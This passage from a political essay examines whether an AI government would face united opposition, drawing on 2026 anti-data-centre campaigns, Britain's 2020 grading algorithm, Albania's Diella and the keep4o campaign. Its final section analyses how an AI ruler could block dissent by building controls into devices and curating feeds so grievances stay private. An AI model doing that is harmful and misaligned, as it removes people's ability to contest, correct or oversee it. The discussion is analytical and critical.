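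In March 2026 conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced shared principles on AI. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a Future of Life Institute press release, presents these as the goals of an emerging "pro-human movement". The organizations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In September Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, would appear together at a "pro-human" event.

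A campaign called Humans First invoked the same "we" in its name. But opponents of the movement soon began describing it in terms of left and right again. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026), an article on a conservative website, alleged that the left was secretly behind the conservative revolt. Whether or not the allegation is true, it shows how an old division can break up a new alliance. Sanders and Bannon also still disagree about immigration and much else, so their cooperation is closer to a single-issue alliance than to a new political identity.

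The movement's most successful campaigns have been against data centres. The news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* argues that opponents of AI had been looking for a target and had settled on data centres for now. It considers them an imperfect target because unions defend them and their effects are local. The article suggests inflation as a better one and cites a Democratic pollster's finding that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". Mouffe would recognize this process, in which politicians connect separate grievances by giving them a common cause.

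However, a family that opposes a data centre because of noise or higher electricity bills has an ordinary material interest and may have no opinion about humans and machines. The aggregative model explains such a family quite well, and the ballot doesn't show which voters were worried about their bills and which wanted to protect humanity.

Voters could act on these feelings in the November 2026 midterm elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and that 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did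 not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

The exit poll doesn't contradict Hashim, because people can care about an issue without changing their vote over it. A lifelong Democrat who worried about AI would have voted for a Democrat anyway. The campaigns also weren't purely spontaneous. By Gage's figures, groups that favour AI safety or populist restrictions on AI spent $44.4 million, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million.

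The ballot measures are the clearest evidence of how people act when they can oppose AI directly, and in this case they voted. Hashim cites Goldman Sachs's warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Opponents of an AI government could not expect to slow it down by voting, because the AI would decide what to do about their objections. The American case therefore shows that people from opposing camps can unite against AI, but it does not show how they would behave if they had no legal way to win.

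### Whether people blame the machine or those behind it

Britain had a short dispute of this kind in August 2020. The pandemic had prevented school exams, so England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. It lowered almost 40 percent of them. Students gathered outside the education ministry and chanted obscenities about the algorithm. After four days the government abandoned the algorithm and used the teachers' grades. Prime Minister Boris Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm", but the head of the regulator resigned and the ministry's top civil servant lost his job.

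The students chanted about software, but they protested outside a ministry because ministers could change the decision. The dispute ended quickly because the ministers changed it. If the algorithm had been the final authority, the students would have had nobody to persuade.

Albania's experience with Diella also suggests that people look for the humans behind an AI. Diella began as an assistant on the government's website in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would rid public procurement of corruption. When a video of Diella addressed parliament, opposition lawmakers shouted and threw objects. Their leader, Sali Berisha, asked who would control Diella, and the opposition challenged the government's decrees in court but lost. In December 2025, prosecutors had the director of the state agency that developed Diella put under house arrest on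 suspicion of rigging tenders.

Albania also had large anti-government protests in 2026. The ones early in the year were mainly about corruption allegations against the deputy prime minister, and the protests are not evidence of a revolt against Diella. Diella may have had little effect on how people felt about the government, because those who already distrusted Rama when he appointed Diella could distrust it for the same reason.

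In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the law professor Michael Livermore argues that even a system that worked perfectly might remove some of the political uses of public contracts. Albania's plan covered contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. Besides matching bids to requirements, officials use contracts to respond to local pressure and to bring newer communities into politics, and local leaders can use them to build alliances against those in power. An algorithm that prevented favours to a minister's cousin might prevent these uses too, though Livermore accepts that corruption may justify using one.

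Livermore distinguishes an "algocracy", in which algorithms support human institutions, from an "algoarchy", in which they have replaced the people who could argue, delay or refuse. In an algoarchy, he writes, there is "no one to persuade, no forum to fight back". A system would still be an algoarchy if it kept employees who clicked "approve" all day. A welfare-optimizing AI government would be an algoarchy.

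Some rulers might find this convenient. American Affairs' *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy* argues that institutions favor automated decisions partly because they protect power from popular pressure, and that people accept them because they have learned to see rules as fairer than personal judgement. But a government can blame an algorithm only while people believe nobody controls it. Students in Britain and lawmakers in Albania didn't believe this for long. An AI government's designers, and the companies that maintained it, would probably become targets too.

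### People who would rather have an AI

Many people might welcome an AI ruler, at least at first. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries whether they would replace some members of parliament with an algorithm. Overall, 51 percent of Europeans were in favour, and in Spain 66 percent were. About three quarters of Chinese participants were also in favour, while 69 percent of British participants and 60 percent of Americans were opposed. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

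Saying yes to such a question is also an easy way to insult politicians. Few voters have chosen an AI when they had a real chance to elect one. In Britain's 2024 election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to let a chatbot and its users decide his votes in parliament. He received 179 votes. A candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised to let a chatbot make his decisions, received about 3 percent. Both were novelty candidates without a party, so they would have struggled anyway.

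Distrust of politicians and populist anger could help bring an AI government to power if people saw the AI as an honest outsider defeating a corrupt elite. But this support would come from dislike of the previous rulers, whom younger residents would not remember, and after a while the AI itself would be the establishment.

Support also depends on whether people see a government as legitimate as well as useful. A government is useful if people like its results, and legitimate, in the sense used here, if they think it has a right to decide and will accept decisions they dislike. In the 1960s the political scientist David Easton similarly distinguished support that depends on what a government delivers from a reservoir of goodwill that sees it through bad times. A welfare-optimizing AI government should be very good at earning the first kind of support, but how much goodwill it had would become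 clear only when something went wrong.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) tested how people judge AI as a political decision-maker in the European Union. Their 572 participants read about decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI alone or by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most influence when politicians decided alone. They rated the quality of the process and the results as highly when politicians worked with AI as when politicians decided alone, but they tended to see an AI deciding by itself as illegitimate. This is one small experiment about the EU, and AI has improved a great deal since then, but that improvement addresses doubts about the results more than doubts about citizens' influence.

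### Attachment to an AI

People can also become fond of an AI. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a chatbot model many users found unusually warm, with a newer one. Users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and users campaigned to save it under the slogan "keep4o". Some wrote that they were losing a friend or a partner. OpenAI said that only about 0.1 percent of its users still chose the model each day, so the campaign represented a small but intense minority.

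Each of these users had formed a private relationship with the chatbot, and they became a group only when the model was threatened. They united against the company that could switch it off. An AI government could win similar affection if it talked to residents every day, helped them with their problems and remembered their children's names. Residents who loved it would be less likely to become hostile to it.

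If some residents loved the AI and others wanted to abolish it, the town would have a new division, and each side might find the other's feelings incomprehensible. Affection for the AI would also make it harder to correct. Residents who thought of it as a friend might treat a proposal to change W as an attack on it, just as some GPT-4o users treated an upgrade as a death.

### Whether an AI government could stop opposition before it forms

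An AI government might never become a common enemy, because opposition to it might never get started. *Erasing Agonism* (*Philosophy & Social Criticism*, 2026) argues that algorithmic governance goes further in suppressing contestation than the scheme Thomas Hobbes proposed in *Leviathan* (1651), in which people give a sovereign almost unlimited power to escape a war of all against all.

A control built into a device may prevent the defiance that a command can provoke. If a ruler bans a poster, a resident of B can still print it, put it up and accept the punishment, and her neighbours may admire her for it. If the town's printers are built not to print the file, she has no poster to put up and can't be tried for it, so her neighbours have no act of defiance to admire. An AI that chose which posts people saw could go further and keep B's residents from finding out that others shared their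 complaint. Each resident's annoyance would then remain private, and no passion in Mouffe's sense would form.

*Dissecting the Algorithmic Leviathan* is more sceptical that algorithmic governance is an entirely new kind of rule. Governments have long tried to keep their critics apart. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead people to act together. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases made later unrest less likely.

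Such control has limits. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid policy. Some held up blank sheets of paper so that censors would have no words to delete. The government abandoned the policy within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran used the revolutions of 1989 to explain why such protests can surprise everyone. When complaining is dangerous, people hide what they think, so each of them underestimates how many others agree. East Germany's secret police had informers almost everywhere but did not foresee how quickly the crowds would grow.

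This kind of silence would be a particular danger to a welfare-optimizing AI government, because it relies on what people report about their satisfaction, and frightened people report that they are satisfied. It could try to infer their real feelings from their behaviour, and might do this much better than any secret police. But the more effectively it prevented people from organizing, the less behaviour it would have to learn from, and measured W could keep rising until a crowd turned out against the government.
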